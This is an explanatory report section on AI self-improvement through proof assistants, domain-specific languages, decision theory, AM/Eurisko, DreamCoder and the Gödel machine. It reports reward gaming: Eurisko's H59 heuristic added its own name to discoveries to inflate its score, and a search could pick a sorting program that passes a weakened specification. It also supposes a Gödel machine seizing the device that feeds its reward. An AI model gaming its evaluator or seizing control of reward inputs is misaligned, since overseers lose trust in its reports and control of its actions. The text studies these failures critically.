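# Can AI improve itself through formal proof, specialised programming languages and decision theory?

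## Proof checkers, specialised languages and decision theory as targets for self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could get better at making itself better. In the classic version, from the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design machines better than itself. In practice, building such a system requires a way to tell real improvements from changes that only look like improvements. The usual methods are human review, which is slow, and checks by tests or other AI models, which miss problems.

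A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write statements and proofs in a formal language. It checks every step mechanically, so it can settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms, or whether a program does what a formal description requires, without relying on anyone's opinion. This section also covers domain-specific languages, which are small programming languages built for one kind of task, and decision theory, which is a formal account of which action an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences.

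### How a proof assistant works

Well-known proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and the HOL family. Much of the AI work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013 and the non-profit Lean FRO now develops. Lean is also a programming language, so one file can hold both code and proofs about it. Its shared library of formalised mathematics, Mathlib, has more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, according to Lean FRO (2026).

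Here is a very short theorem with its proof. The statement comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

```lean
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  rw [h]
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers, `a` and `b`, and an assumption, `h`, that `a` equals `b`. The claim, `b = a`, follows the colon. The second line proves this with one tactic, a command that transforms the goal, which is the statement still to be proved. This tactic uses `h` to replace `a` with `b` in the goal, leaving `b = b`, which Lean proves automatically because everything equals itself.

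Lean then translates the tactic into a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in a minimal language, and passes the term to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. Bugs in the tactics, or in the program that suggested them, don't undermine this check, because the kernel examines only the finished term. The guide *What is the kernel?* calls this the de Bruijn criterion, following the computer scientist Adam Chlipala. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography, where a small trusted checker verifies the result of a search that nobody needs to trust. This is attractive for self-improvement because whatever proposes the changes doesn't have to be reliable.

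Lean FRO's *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* separates two ways in which a computer can help with a theorem, finding a proof and verifying one. Verifying is far easier. A checker goes through a finished proof and confirms that each step follows from definitions and earlier results by a permitted rule. A theorem prover, the program that searches, has to choose the steps. If ten tactics look plausible at every point and the proof needs twenty in a row, the prover faces 10²⁰ possible sequences, while the checker looks at the twenty steps it receives. (This is a little generous to the checker, since one step can hide a long calculation. It is generous to the prover too: nothing guarantees beforehand that a proof of twenty steps exists, or any proof at all.)

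Language models have become good at guessing, which greatly narrows the search for a proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes EasyProver, a system that proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a formal collection of problems from a North American undergraduate competition. It also proved the Lean versions of all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. EasyProver uses an off-the-shelf model with no extra training, and adds parallel search and a fast service for running Lean. The model may have seen published solutions to old Putnam problems in training, so the Olympiad result is probably better evidence, though it covers only six problems. The kernel checked every proof, so their correctness does not depend on how the model found them.

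Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means, and the kernel checks only the proof's validity. Users should still list the axioms behind a result, because a proof can rest on an unfinished lemma or an added axiom. The same guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious code and describes stricter checks for them. Independent programs can also re-check the same proof term. The kernel also does not assess whether a theorem was worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

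### From theorems to programs

The same machinery works on software once someone writes a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do. Formal verification means proving that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers, whereas a test suite tries only some inputs. Sorting a list of numbers is the standard teaching example. The course notes *Specifications in Practice* write the requirement in Lean as follows:

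```lean
def CorrectSort (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Nat,
    List.Sorted (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) ∧   -- the output is in ascending order
    sort xs ~ xs                      -- the output is a permutation of the input
```

In words: for every list `xs`, the output is in ascending order, and it contains the same elements as `xs`, each the same number of times. Now leave out the last line. The following program passes:

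```lean
def emptySort : List Nat → List Nat := fun _ => []
```

Given the list 3, 1, 2 it returns the empty list, and given anything else it returns the empty list again. An empty list is in ascending order, since it contains no pair of elements in the wrong order. So the kernel would accept a proof that `emptySort` meets the shortened specification on every input. `emptySort` also runs faster than any real sorting program, which means that an automated search for the fastest program that passes would be likely to end up here. The permutation clause rules it out. (If the ordering clause goes instead, a program that returns its input untouched will pass.)

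No proof can show that a specification captures what people wanted. The textbook chapter *Insertion Sort* addresses this by defining "in order" twice, once by comparing neighbouring elements and once by comparing elements at any two positions in the list. The proof that the definitions are equivalent is left as an exercise. Their equivalence raises confidence in the specification but doesn't prove that it matches what people wanted. Proving the sorting program correct is easy with the first definition and much harder with the second, so the phrasing of a requirement affects how much work the proof takes, even when the meaning is the same.

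AI systems already do this kind of work on real software. Lean FRO describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used C library for data compression, into Lean. The converted code passed the test suite, and the AI proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, as long as the data fit within a stated size limit. This guarantee is useful, but two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it, so the test suite is still needed.

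EasyProver also proved or refuted 597 of 600 proof obligations from program verification and all 189 tasks in a benchmark called VERINA. The supply of specifications is harder to scale. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes that writing them takes expertise in programming, specification and proof, and that existing benchmarks therefore contain only hundreds of tasks. Its pipeline automatically generates both the programs and the specifications. A proof then shows that a program and its specification agree with each other, which is enough for practice problems but not for a program that somebody intends to use.

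### Specialised languages and decision theory

A domain-specific language, such as SQL for database queries, gives up generality to make one kind of task short to express and easy to analyse. Lean FRO gives a much smaller example, which the Google engineer Andres Erbsen defined inside Lean as a challenge. It only has commands for doing nothing, assigning a value to a variable, reading an input, and running one command after another. Its complete meaning therefore fits in a few lines of Lean, and proofs about its programs follow a fixed pattern. One family of programs reads a number, copies it, and then repeatedly doubles the copy and subtracts the original; the theorem is that the copy always ends with the value it started with. Specialised languages appeal to AI developers because a search has fewer wrong programs to try, and a ready-made command for a common pattern can make a long program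 short enough for the search to find. A system that invents such commands changes the space it searches next.

Decision theory starts from an agent with a set of available actions, beliefs about how the world might turn out, and a utility function, which puts a number on how good each outcome is. The standard rule is to choose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(a,s),$$

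where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world. Rewriting one's own code is an action like any other, so the rule applies to it. Say a rewrite has a 90% chance of saving ten hours of computing and a 10% chance of wasting fifty. The expected saving is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 hours, and an agent whose only goal is to save computing time should adopt the rewrite, although nobody can prove that it will help. An agent that waited for a proof would turn it down. Decision theorists disagree about which probability belongs in the formula when the agent's own choice is evidence about the world, so "the optimal choice" depends partly on which theory one accepts.

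### What a system can change, and where formal tools come in

Suppose an AI system writes sorting programs. It could improve its product by finding a faster program along with a proof of `CorrectSort`, though this would leave the system itself no better. It could improve its workflow, which is the code, prompts and tools around the language model, for instance by finding a better way to look up lemmas in Mathlib. It could improve its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, by training on the programs that passed. Or it could change the criterion by which it judges changes, here the specification and the speed test. Deleting the permutation clause from the specification would immediately improve the speed scores but make the system useless. Sometimes a criterion does need changing, though. If people had started with only the ordering clause, they would have been right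 to add the permutation clause.

Surveys of the field make similar distinctions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates changes to the model from changes to its scaffolding, or workflow. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves, and gave the evaluator a separate category because, they argue, "better" has no meaning without one. Nearly all of the papers study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator. Chen and colleagues also rank evaluators, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided judgement of its own work at the bottom, and observe that self-improvement has worked best where the evaluator was strongest. The literature is very young (74% of the papers appeared in 2026) and a single annotator classified the papers, so the ranking is better treated as a hypothesis that the cases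 can test.

One of three roles formal tools can play in self-improvement is to supply a training reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gives a proof a score of 1 if it passes Lean's check and 0 otherwise. This score teaches a model little when all its attempts fail, so the paper also scores individual tactics. A tactic that runs without an error counts as a verified step even if the proof is never finished. But a valid step can lead nowhere, so the model is partly rewarded for steps that make no progress towards a proof.

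A formal tool can also be used to block any change that doesn't come with a proof. The strictest design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, provided it can first prove that the rewrite is beneficial. The proof must cover the machine's own future performance, which is much harder to specify than the order of a list. A less strict design would require a proof only that the new code gives the same answers as the old code, and would measure speed by timing it.

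Finally, the proof tool itself may improve. Erbsen's small language showed that, with Lean's default framework for tactics, the time to prove a program correct grew faster than the program's length. Lean FRO responded with a new framework, SymM, under which the time grows in proportion to length for programs of up to 1,000 repetitions. Velvet, a program verifier built in Lean, had run about three times slower than the established verifier Dafny. In preliminary results, it beat Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks after moving to SymM. People led this work, but Lean FRO suggests that it could also improve AI, since better tactics make for shorter proofs, which make better training data, which makes better provers. This is plausible, but each step needs to be measured separately.

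### When improvement counts as recursive

Three questions apply to every case that follows. The first is whether the system improved a product, its workflow, its weights or its criterion. The second is what checked the improvement and who chose the standard for that check. The third is whether the gain contributed to the next round of improvement.

Self-improvement is recursive when a change the system adopts makes it better at producing further improvements. A faster sorting program qualifies only if the system does enough sorting in its own work for the extra speed to help it find the next improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same criterion, which is whether a retained modification changes how the system produces the next one. The system may be larger than a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)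 includes combinations of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It adds that AI doing a growing share of research does not by itself show that this is happening.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sets a higher bar. He expects a truly recursive system to make improvements that grow over time rather than diminish. His counterexample is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. In his illustrative, unmeasured figures, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and nothing after a few more. The compiler runs faster, but this does not help it find optimisations it missed before. Buying more memory fails for the same reason, since it gives the system more resources but no more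 skill at improving itself.

It seems better to leave Yampolskiy's requirement of ever-growing gains out of the definition, because each gain can produce another, smaller one. If a 10% gain in capability leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, halving each time, the total approaches roughly 20%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model AI progress along these lines in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their models, the outcome depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They roughly estimate that today's loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

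Niu and colleagues point out that the agent with the best results today may not produce the strongest successors, so a rising score isn't enough to establish that one improvement helps produce the next. The direct test is to give the old and new versions the same budget to look for improvements, then compare the resulting improvements on held-out problems, which played no part in training or selection.

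## Eurisko and DreamCoder: programs that extend their own language

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built two early programs designed to improve their own methods of discovery. AM (1976) invented mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which followed in the early 1980s, also invented rules for inventing them. Neither program used a proof checker. Which ideas they kept depended on trial runs, the scores the programs gave their own ideas, and Lenat's reading of the output. DreamCoder, a system from 2020, addressed the same problem with a numerical measure of whether a new idea is worth keeping. In all three systems, the language in which the program writes its ideas strongly affects which ideas it can find.

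### How AM got from sets to prime numbers

Lenat's (1976) program *AM* started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to explore. AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots for properties such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Most slots were blank at the start, and AM only chose slots and tried to fill them. It kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, and took the task with the best reasons. Sometimes filling a slot produced a new concept. Other heuristics then estimated how interesting the concept was, and AM discarded the dull ones and created full records for the best.

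The definition of a concept was a small program in Lisp, a programming language that works on lists. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives the example of a set of sets, which looks like this in simplified notation:

```lisp
(lambda (s)
  (and (is-set s)             ; s is a set
       (every is-set s)))     ; and so is each element of s
```

To generalise this, AM could replace `is-set` with `is-list` in both places, which would define a list of lists. It needed no understanding of lists to do this. AM treated the new code as the definition of some concept, and might later search for examples of it. Changing only the second `is-set` would also have produced a sensible definition, of a set whose elements are all lists.

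AM reached numbers by a similar route. One of its heuristics was to loosen any condition that ten times as many objects failed as met. Almost none of the pairs of sets AM tried passed its equality test, so it loosened the test to "has the same length as". It then used a second heuristic, Canonize, to find a standard form in which any two lists of the same length would be equal. According to the reconstruction in Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987), AM did this by replacing every element with the same token, T. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T), which can stand for the number three. AM obtained addition and multiplication by restricting its existing operations to these objects. Lenat, rather than AM, named the objects "Numbers".

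AM then turned to divisors. Using a rule about extreme cases, it looked at the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are the primes if we exclude 1, and at numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat didn't know of the second concept, though the mathematician Ramanujan had defined it in 1915. By restricting addition to primes, AM arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It couldn't prove anything and could only test conjectures on examples.

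Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour. His evaluation chapter, *Evaluating AM* (1978), has a more useful count. AM defined about 200 new concepts. About 130 were acceptable, in the sense that a mathematician might have considered them, and some two dozen were significant. The other sixty or seventy were hopeless. One tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third thing. Another was the operation of composing functions, composed with itself. AM's scores did a reasonable job of telling these apart: it rated the bad concepts far below the good ones in all but two cases, and spent about half as many tasks on them. (Lenat decided which concepts were good, so this measures agreement with him.)

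Lenat also tried giving every concept the same starting worth score, and AM did worse but kept working. When he removed the concept of equality, AM never discovered numbers. This suggests that the concepts AM started with mattered more than their starting scores.

### Why the discoveries dried up

According to *Evaluating AM*, the program was limited mainly by a shortage of heuristics that suited what it had found, not by computing time. Lenat had written rules for sets and operations, but AM had to supply any rules specific to numbers. It could not, so it explored numbers with rules meant for objects in general. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) likewise attributes AM's ultimate limit to its failure to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

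Haase, who partly rebuilt both of Lenat's programs, found a more specific obstacle. Canonize, the rule that had produced numbers, worked only once. It recognised only a handful of differences between lists, such as a change of order or an added element. The number (T, T, T) has no further structure of that kind, so Canonize could do nothing with the numbers it had produced. A better version would have grouped numbers, for example by their remainder after division by seven. Haase concludes that a discovery program keeps going only if the concepts it forms can serve as inputs to the process that formed them. This is close to the report's test for recursion, and AM failed it at its most impressive step, the production of numbers. Haase designed a version of Canonize for his own program, Cyrano, to meet this requirement, but in 1987 it had not yet worked a second time either.

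Lenat later gave Lisp much of the credit for AM's success. He writes that AM was moving through a space of short Lisp programs. Lisp happens to express elementary mathematics very briefly, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often produces the code for another. As AM built concepts out of earlier ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same small changes stopped producing anything useful. Lenat says this makes AM's success look much more like a fluke.

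It's hard to tell how much of the remaining credit belongs to the heuristics. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, complain that AI researchers build impressive programs without clearly stating the theory in them, which leaves others little to build on. They use AM as their example and call its techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat's evaluation supports them on one point. He had combined many of the heuristics into large pieces of code, so he couldn't easily measure what each one contributed. He also knew that a rule added to obtain one missing discovery might merely encode that discovery. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Haase's reconstruction partly explains them, but it doesn't measure what each rule contributed.

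### Eurisko: heuristics that work on heuristics

Lenat tried the obvious remedy, which was to treat heuristics as one more kind of concept and let them modify each other. The results were terrible time after time. Many of the heuristics' IF and THEN parts ran to more than a page of Lisp, and a small change to that much code usually breaks it.

Over about six years, Lenat divided the two parts of each rule into dozens of smaller slots. For example, many rules printed something just before they finished, so he made "finally print" a separate slot and deleted the printing code from all the THEN parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old kinds of change began to produce useful heuristics again. The operations that made the changes were nearly the same as before, so their renewed success is fairly good evidence for his diagnosis, although he also improved other parts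 of the system over the same period.

Eurisko could also extend this language. During its work on circuit design, the slot listing a device's parts accumulated dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One heuristic detected the overcrowding, and others found a way to sort the entries. Eurisko then replaced the slot with separate ones for gates, wires and other components, so later rules could refer to them more precisely. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

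In one example of this loop, Eurisko applied a heuristic that recommended generalising anything with a good record. A rule called H12 had often been useful, so Eurisko replaced an AND in its conditions with an OR. The looser conditions were met much more often, but the new rule was never truly relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so it followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and a variant of one other. This is a small step, though recursive in the sense defined earlier.

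The total yield was modest. In about 500 hours on set theory and number theory, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting. Of these, 11 were valuable new heuristics and 7 were useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was a powerful rule specific to mathematics. One was to look for a fast method whenever an inverse operation will be needed even once. It arose because Eurisko had wasted a lot of time factoring numbers. Lenat thought the program would have run better with this rule from the start, which seems plausible but is only his judgement.

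Eurisko also tried to improve its own program. In Lisp, EQUAL compares the contents of two structures, while the faster EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began to substitute it in its own code. Most of these substitutions caused bugs, but a few were improvements. Its changes to the code that controlled its main loop always caused bugs. Eurisko could only test a change by running the code. If it had been able to require a proof that the old and new code gave the same answers, it would have kept the good substitutions and rejected the others.

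### A winning fleet and a heuristic that took the credit

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules run to more than a hundred pages. A ship has about 50 parameters, each with about ten possible values, so there are roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships and even more possible fleets.

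Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the game. Eurisko then designed fleets and simulated battles between them. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser, looked for a general rule that would have favoured the winning design, and used the rule to guide its next designs. This took 1,300 hours of computing. About every 12 hours, Lenat removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. The journalist George Johnson quotes him as saying he never played the game by hand, so his share presumably came from judging rules, not from skill at the game.

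Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. It had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, while most opponents brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge weapon. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982.

These tournaments are a better test than the program's own scores, because Eurisko had no part in running them. The second win also gives some evidence that an earlier gain helped with a later one, though only for one rule within one game, and with a person helping. While preparing for 1981, Eurisko formed the rule that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. Many of its old designs were illegal or useless in 1982, but this rule quickly led it to a ship with almost no defences, which filled a key role in the new fleet.

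Much of what Eurisko found was loopholes in the rules. When a ship's crew took a hit, the rules reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, enough to keep the ship running. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so this was a legitimate answer to the problem he had set, though he accepted that little of it would apply to real navies.

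The same kind of search also found a loophole in Eurisko itself. Eurisko rated each heuristic's worth on a scale up to about 1,000, and a new one called H59 quickly rose to 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what made it so good. They found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Luckily, it was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated. Because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, they could have altered any safeguard written there, so Lenat added a small protected layer that the rest of the system couldn't modify. Protecting the code stops a rule from rewriting its own score, but it doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong thing.

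In circuit design, people still made the most important choice of language. Eurisko began with descriptions of charge carriers moving through semiconductor materials, and soon rediscovered several standard components because they were short expressions in that language. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor advising the project, thought this level was too low, so the team switched to describing the paths along which current flows. Heuristics about symmetry then almost immediately produced a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. About one in 500 of Eurisko's plausible candidates was interesting. Lenat remarks that at one in a billion the problem would have been beyond the machines of the 1980s, and at one in five nobody would have needed an AI program. A change of language can change this rate enough to make an intractable problem feasible, or a feasible one easy.

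### DreamCoder: adding a routine when it saves space

*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that learns a specialised programming language by solving problems. The system starts with some basic operations and a collection of tasks, then cycles through one waking phase and two sleep phases.

In the waking phase it looks for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network looks at each task and predicts which parts of the language are likely to appear in a solution, so the search can try the likeliest programs first. The first sleep phase goes through the programs that worked and turns patterns they share into new routines. Suppose that two of the solutions add 1 to every number in a list and double every number in a list:

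```lisp
(defun add-one-all (xs)
  (if (null xs) nil
      (cons (+ 1 (car xs)) (add-one-all (cdr xs)))))

(defun double-all (xs)
  (if (null xs) nil
      (cons (* 2 (car xs)) (double-all (cdr xs)))))
```

Both walk through the list and do something to each element. Only the "something" differs, so it can become an input to a shared routine:

```lisp
(defun for-each (f xs)
  (if (null xs) nil
      (cons (funcall f (car xs)) (for-each f (cdr xs)))))
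```

Now `(for-each f xs)` applies any operation `f` to every element of the list `xs`, and a later search can use it without rediscovering how to walk through a list.

The second sleep phase trains the neural network. The system draws random programs from its current language and treats what each one computes as an imaginary task. The network practises predicting the program from the task, with the original program as the correct answer. New routines appear in these programs too, so the network learns when to use them.

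The system needs a way to decide which patterns deserve a routine. AM would have asked whether the pattern was interesting. DreamCoder asks, roughly, whether the routine makes the whole collection shorter, counting both the programs and the language itself. If a piece of code is $s$ symbols long, appears $n$ times, and takes $c$ symbols to call once it has a name, then

$$\text{saving} = ns - (s + nc).$$

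Take a piece of 20 symbols that appears ten times, with a call of one symbol. Written out each time it takes 200 symbols. As a routine it takes 20 symbols for the definition and 10 for the calls, which makes 30, so the saving is 170. If the piece appears twice, the saving is 40 − 22 = 18. If it appears once, the routine takes 21 symbols where the original took 20, and the language is better off without it. (DreamCoder actually works with probabilities, but these translate into lengths: a program with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to write down.)

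The routine reduces search much more than it reduces storage. Suppose the language has 30 symbols, and the next task needs the same 20-symbol piece plus five more symbols. A blind search through programs of 25 symbols has 30²⁵ possibilities, or about 8 × 10³⁶. With the routine as a 31st symbol, the program is only six symbols long, and there are 31⁶ possibilities, or about 900 million. A computer can try 900 million programs but not 8 × 10³⁶, so in practice the system can solve the task only if it has the routine.

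Each addition also enlarges the search, because there is one more symbol to consider at every step. For a six-symbol program that doesn't use the new routine, going from 30 symbols to 31 adds about 22% to the number of possibilities. Adding a hundred useless routines would multiply that number by more than 6,000. A well-trained network reduces the extra work by steering the search away from routines that don't suit the task. This is one reason to combine the sleep phase that adds routines with the one that trains the network.

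DreamCoder therefore changes both its language and the weights of its network, and each cycle starts from the results of the last. It meets Haase's requirement, since new routines can use earlier ones. It also has a more reliable check than AM, because it can run a program to see whether it solves the task, and its measure of length doesn't depend on anyone's taste. However, that measure only shows that a routine would have shortened programs the system has already found, so whether the routine helps with new tasks has to be tested on those tasks.

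The paper presents applications in eight domains and describes the design as combining two earlier ideas, learning shared structure across many programs and using a neural network to guide search. A rise in the number of solved tasks is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because either part could be responsible. Researchers can separate their effects by stopping the library from growing while the network continues to train, then comparing the results on new tasks. Researchers have directly checked the library's contribution in later language-model systems.

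### Language models and the single-use library

Two of these systems are LEGO-Prover, which builds a collection of lemmas in the proof assistant Isabelle, and TroVE, which builds a collection of Python functions for mathematical problems. Both are supposed to improve by saving useful tools and reusing them, and the LEGO-Prover and TroVE papers report higher accuracy.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, found that the systems reused what they had saved extremely rarely. They then removed parts of the systems to find out where the gains came from. The results pointed mainly to two methods that can help even without a library: self-correction, in which a model repairs its own failed attempts, and self-consistency, in which it produces several answers and chooses the most common one.

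*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examines LEGO-Prover more closely on miniF2F, a set of formal problems drawn largely from mathematics competitions. It counts each appearance of a lemma in a successful proof after the first as a reuse. In 189 successful proofs by the small model GPT-4o mini, no lemma was reused verbatim, and a lemma's name reappeared only once. With the larger GPT-4o, on a fifth of the problems, the system put 121 different lemmas in the prompts, and the model reused none of them. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to the problems that produced them.

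A lemma in the prompt might still help without being copied, for instance by suggesting an approach, and a count of repeated text or names would miss this. But a lemma that serves only as an example doesn't shorten later proofs in the way that `for-each` shortens later programs. By DreamCoder's measure, almost nothing in LEGO-Prover's library would be worth keeping, since a lemma that appears in one proof takes up more room than it saves. Isabelle's check can't filter out such lemmas, because it only establishes that a lemma is true.

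These results come from 2024 models, and stronger models may write more general lemmas. The choice of problems probably matters too. Competition problems are meant to differ from one another, so even a good lemma from one may help little with the next. A library is more likely to be useful in a long project that keeps reusing the same definitions, as Mathlib does.

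## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof of benefit

Eurisko often broke its own code because it could only learn what a change did by running the changed code. A Gödel machine would change its code only after proving that the change will be beneficial. Schmidhuber (2003) set out the design in *Gödel Machines* while at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine also refers to itself, in that it holds a complete description of its own code and proves theorems about what that code will do.

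### The parts of the machine

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The solver works on the machine's task and can be any existing method, good or bad. The proof searcher looks for changes to the code, along with proofs that they help. In simplified form:

```text
repeat until the machine's life ends:
    run the solver for a while
    run the proof searcher for a while
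    if the searcher has proved that switching at time t1 beats carrying on:
        wait until t1
        run switchprog     # may rewrite anything, including this loop
```

The machine has a single life of $T$ time steps and may receive a reward $r$ at each step. It cannot try out a change for a whole lifetime and then start again, which is one reason to want proofs. Its usual goal is the expected total reward from now until the end:

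$$u(s,\mathrm{Env}) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\mathrm{time}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,\mathrm{Env}\right]$$

Here $s$ is everything in the machine's memory, $\mathrm{Env}$ is the state of its environment, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment behaves. $\mu$ may be unknown, except that it belongs to a known set of distributions. Programmers can choose a different goal, such as making the worst case as good as possible, if they can state it formally.

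The searcher needs axioms to prove anything about this quantity. The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory; for instance, the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps. The reward axioms give the penalty for computing and the value of certain inputs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total goes up by 3 whenever a particular pair of input bits is 11. The environment axioms limit how the outside world can respond, and can range from a complete prediction to the weak assumption of "some computable distribution". The remaining axioms cover arithmetic, probability, the utility function and the machine's initial memory, including its own code. A program can contain its own description without circularity, just as existing programs can print their own text.

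The searcher produces proofs indirectly, by trying out small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs using six fixed instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems. None of them can add a line that doesn't follow, so a bad technique wastes time but cannot produce an invalid proof. The kernel of a proof assistant gives the same protection. A more unusual instruction reads part of the memory and records what it found as a theorem, such as "at time 7,775,555 these four bits were 1001". This is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output.

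### The target theorem

The searcher also writes `switchprog`, the program that would carry out the rewrite. It may replace the solver, the searcher, the axioms or even the utility function. The machine runs it only after proving the target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathrm{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,\mathrm{Env}(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathrm{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,\mathrm{Env}(t_1)\big]$$

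The time $t_1$ is in the near future because finding and checking a proof takes time. If the proof arrives after $t_1$, the machine does not switch. The switchbit determines whether `switchprog` runs, and $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". The left-hand side is the expected reward for the rest of the machine's life if it runs `switchprog` at $t_1$, and the right-hand side is the expected reward if it keeps its present code.

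The right-hand side, the reward from carrying on, includes the effect of every rewrite that the proof searcher would find later, because the searcher is part of the present code. Suppose a rewrite available now would bring 100 units of reward but delete the searcher, while the present solver would bring 80 if nothing ever changed. If the searcher would soon find another rewrite that brings 120, the target theorem is false, because 100 is less than 120, and the machine should wait.

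The global optimality theorem states that whenever the machine runs a `switchprog` because it has proved a target theorem, doing so has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows almost directly from the target theorem, whose right-hand side, the expected utility of waiting, already includes all the alternatives. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber argues that a consistent set of axioms could not have proved it. But consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world, so for the result to hold for a real machine, they must also be true of that machine and its surroundings.

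The same reasoning addresses the worry that a rewritten machine might later rewrite itself badly. The left-hand side of the target theorem covers the machine's whole remaining life, so a proof of the theorem also accounts for the effects of later rewrites. The design is therefore recursive and needs no separate mechanism for improving the improver. Including later rewrites also makes the theorem much harder to prove, because the machine has to reason about what its own prover will accept in future. Löb's theorem, which the next section covers, limits how far a prover can prove that its own proofs are sound.

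### What "optimal" leaves open

The theorem applies only to the rewrites a machine makes, and doesn't guarantee that it will make any. A Gödel machine that never finds a proof still satisfies the theorem, even though it runs its initial solver for its whole lifetime and uses part of that time on a fruitless search. "Globally optimal" means that, under the machine's axioms and utility function, adopting the new code is better than continuing with its current searcher. The new code may not be the best possible, because a better rewrite that the searcher would never reach doesn't count towards the value of waiting, on the right-hand side.

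The proof requirement partly protects the utility function, because the machine can replace it only after proving that the replacement is better by the old function's standard. Awarding a million points for nothing would not make a new function better, since those points have no value under the old one. This rules out the crudest version of what happened with Eurisko's H59, the heuristic that gained a high score by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries.

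However, the machine will pursue its original standard faithfully even if that standard is bad. For example, the axiom described earlier gives 3 points whenever two input bits read 11. If the machine could prove that seizing control of the device that sends those bits would keep them at 11, the target theorem would justify doing so. Schmidhuber discusses a related case, in which the most rewarding behaviour is to repeat one pleasurable action forever as fast as possible. The machine might then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but a programmer could create one by accident.

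### The cost of the first proof

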